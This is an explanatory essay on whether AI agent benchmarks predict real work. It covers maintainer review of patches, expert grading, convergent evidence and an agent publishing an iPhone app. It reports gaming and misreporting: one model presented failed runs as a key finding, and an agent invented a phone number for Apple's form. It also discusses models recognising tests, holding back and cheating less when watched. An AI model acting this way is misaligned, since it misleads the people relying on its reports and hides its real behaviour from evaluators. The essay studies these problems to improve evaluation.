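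Psychologists call the evidence *predictive* if the criterion is measured after the test, and *concurrent* if both are measured at about the same time. Predictive evidence is usually more convincing, but it takes longer to collect. By the time a company knows how an agent performed over a year, it has probably replaced the agent. Most of the evidence on agents is therefore concurrent.

### Would the maintainers merge the patch?

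In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code and gave a reason if they would not. They did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

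The reviewers also assessed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged, and merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

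If the same held for the agent in the bug-repair example, about 60 of its 120 passing patches would be good enough to merge unchanged. The other 60 would not all be wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others only because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Patches in the second group may still fix the bug, but a maintainer has to spend time on them before merging them. GPT-5's patches had substantially worse code quality than those of the Claude models, which test scores don't measure.

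METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might well fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. This may have made them less suspicious of faults in how the code worked. Psychologists call it *criterion contamination* when a judge knows the result that the judgement is supposed to check.

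The study counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. A check of 31 failing patches for 27 issues found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of issues with a valid failing patch could still be as high as 19%.

In an earlier comparison from 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The newer study has outside reviewers, more models and 95 tasks, but the code changes are much smaller, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the earlier one. Larger changes give an agent more chances to write code that a maintainer would object to, so the gap may be wider than 24 points on bigger jobs.

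A constant gap between test scores and merge rates would matter little to someone who only wants to follow progress, but it is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### When the expert and the test disagree

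The maintainers rejected 32% of the patches that their own projects had merged, which shows that expert judgement also has measurement error. Standards may have changed since the original merge, and two maintainers of one project may disagree about style. Many of the objections were probably minor, since the maintainers rated these patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

Dividing by 0.68 is the same correction that evaluators use for a faulty grader, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, a merge rate of 34% would correspond to

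$$\frac{0.34 + 0.9 - 1}{0.68 + 0.9 - 1} \approx 41\%$$

and not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so even if maintainers never accept bad patches, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Errors in the criterion also weaken its correlation with the test. In classical test theory, the correlation that an evaluator observes is

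$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the test and the criterion. With a test reliability of 0.9 and an expert reliability of 0.6, even a perfect test would correlate with the expert's ratings at only 0.73, and an observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true one of about 0.68. Averaging the ratings of two such experts would raise the ceiling to 0.82. At least some of the work therefore needs a second reviewer, since one expert's ratings alone don't reveal how reliable they are.

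If an expert reviewer rejects a patch that passed, the tests may be too weak, the reviewer may be mistaken, or the reviewer may be judging something the tests were never meant to cover. The reason for the rejection helps to distinguish these cases. For example, a reviewer who rejects CodeStory's SymPy patch can write a test that the patch fails. An objection to a variable name can't be tested this way, and it isn't evidence that the grader was wrong. Even if the reviewer accepts the patch, the reviewer and the tests may have missed the same fault.

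### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether measures agree because they measure the same ability. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between different measures of the same ability. *Discriminant evidence* is a lack of close agreement between measures of different abilities. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* shows both kinds of evidence for at least two abilities, each measured with at least two methods.

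Suppose an evaluator measures 40 agents on bug repair and customer service, once with automatic graders and once with experts, and finds these correlations:

| | Repair, automatic | Service, automatic | Repair, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, automatic | 0.70 | | |
| Repair, experts | 0.55 | 0.35 | |
| Service, experts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The automatic scores and the experts' ratings correlate moderately for repair (0.55) and service (0.50). Both figures are higher than the correlations between different abilities measured by different methods (0.35 and 0.30), as they should be. But the automatic repair score correlates more strongly with the automatic service score (0.70) than with the experts' ratings of repair. The automatic tests apparently both measure something that has little to do with either ability, perhaps skill at working out what graders check. Without the experts'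 ratings, the evaluator might have taken the 0.70 as evidence of a general ability to do agents' work.

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for AI because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks correlate. Comparing models of similar overall strength helps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software version it scored 164 to Fable's 167. The two versions therefore seem to measure partly different things. But the gaps are small, and a model's index value can move by about as much. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, two points above Lee's figure.

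### Predicting benchmarks left out of the analysis

Hardy and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate each model's general strength, separating it from the effects of tasks, scaffolds and individual benchmarks. To test whether the estimate carries over to other tests, they compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. They did the same with each model's plain average score. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the leaderboard's small version of SWE-bench Verified before predicting results on the full version, and its τ-bench airline tasks before predicting results on τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench.

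They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Benchmark left out | Models | Average score | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (using software tools) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
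| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The estimate predicted all four rankings better than the average did, but the comparison uses very few models. On τ²-bench, the estimate correctly ordered 14 of the 15 pairs formed by six models and the average ordered 10, so the largest improvement in the table is a difference of four pairs. The 95% intervals for the improvement all include or touch zero. It is mildly reassuring that the average never became the better predictor when any one model was removed.

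Part of the advantage may come from gaps in the data. Only nine of the leaderboard's 54 models were tested on every benchmark, and a plain average can rank a model too low if it was tested on the harder ones. An average adjusted for difficulty would be a stronger baseline and might do nearly as well.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is convergent evidence from one family of methods. All four benchmarks are standardised tests, and if developers train for such tests in general, the scores could agree well without predicting performance at work. Hardy and colleagues do not claim that their estimate is valid for every use.

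### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI has compared its benchmark index with work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Graders used a rubric of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and Epoch could hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

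A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so its score does not mean that it is two thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report.

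*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six newer models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index. The index therefore seems to miss something that matters for this work, though it is hard to say how much from so few tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the 17-point gap would run from about 0 to 34 points.

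The tasks also come from a single employer with its own taste in charts and research. Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped making basic charts once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. This is a sensible way to find out what still needs a person, but it partly explains why no model ever passes. Having models grade the work would not be a good way to add more tasks, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

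The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 freelance jobs from the platform Upwork, which took people 29 hours on average, and professionals judge whether the agent's result is as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the standings for 10 November:

| Model | Jobs completed to the freelancer's standard | Epoch's index in October |
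|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | not yet listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | tied for first |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | tied for first |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 166 |

The four models with an October index value rank in the same order on both measures, and models that tie on the index score within a point of each other on the freelance jobs. This is decent convergent evidence for the index, although the gap between the two pairs is small enough to be due to chance. Fable 5.2's large lead is also consistent with its high score on Epoch's own tasks.

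Such tests don't measure the whole job. The freelance jobs involve no conversations with the client and no projects lasting months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on this index and two similar tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can take over a whole profession.

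Records of everyday use could fill some of that gap. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents manage much shorter tasks at work than benchmark trends predict, and that the difference is growing. The argument is based on data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. Such data are realistic, but employees choose which tasks to hand over. If they give an agent messier work because it has improved, its measured success can stagnate while its ability rises.

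### An agent publishes an app

A benchmark has to specify its tasks precisely, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that this makes the tasks easy to train for. Some platforms run both benchmarks and training environments. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a few long runs with human help, which they call *open-world evaluations*. The agent works in a real setting, and evaluators read its logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

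In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold and had its own computer and accounts. The code was easy to write, but the agent also had to sign the app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a review by people it did not control.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

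People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the evaluators' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent had lost track of where its login details were stored. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A simulated App Store might not have included a phone number field, in which case its designers would not have learned that the agent would make one up.

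One success in one attempt shows that an agent can do this at all, which is what Apple needs to know if it wants to prepare for a large number of such apps. Like the office shop that Claude ran, the trial provides neither a success rate nor a comparison between agents. Statistically, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The trial also did not test whether the agent could respond to objections, because Apple's reviewers raised none.

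Because people helped, the result supports only the claim that an agent can publish an app with a person on call. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that counting the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. A paying customer would probably count the crash as a failure.

Repeating the trial 50 times would give a useful success rate, and building and submitting the apps would cost only about $1,250. But Apple's reviewers would then have to review 50 pointless apps, which is why the researchers stopped their two practice runs before submission. Open-world trials therefore seem most useful for discovering what a benchmark leaves out, such as forms that require information the agent doesn't have. Designers can then include these features in tasks that are easy to repeat.

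Apple's approval is also an imperfect criterion. Its reviewers accepted an app with a false phone number, a sound switch that did nothing and visible formatting errors in its screenshot. The maintainers in METR's study were stricter, rejecting nearly a third of the patches their projects had already accepted, so an agent's success in "real work" can depend heavily on who checks it.

### Agents that recognise a test

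People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, which psychologists call *reactivity*. For example, hospital staff may wash their hands more often while an inspector is on the ward. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo which found, across several generations of AI models, that models increasingly recognise evaluations and may change their behaviour in response. An agent that starts every run with an empty memory can't get used to being observed, as people tend to do when an observer stays for weeks.

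Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They reasoned that a capable model might guess this anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knows about the test. The second argument is valid only for successes, because a model that recognises a test may hold back.

Knowing about the test can also change how an agent succeeds. The researchers had told their agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number.

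Test recognition is a much bigger problem when the claim is about what an agent tends to do. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises half of the tests, the evaluator measures a cheating rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The evaluator would report that cheating had fallen by almost two thirds, although the agent still cheats in 10% of its runs at work.

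To test whether an agent cheats more or less when a task looks like a test, evaluators can run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and empty mailboxes, and one with realistic details. This is better than comparing runs in which the agent writes that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, and the tasks that look most artificial may also be the easiest to cheat on. A difference in cheating between the versions suggests that the agent reacts to the signs. If there is no difference, the agent may have ignored the signs or recognised both versions as tests. Logs from ordinary use avoid that ambiguity, provided customers agree to share them and reviewers can tell from them what each customer had allowed the agent to do.
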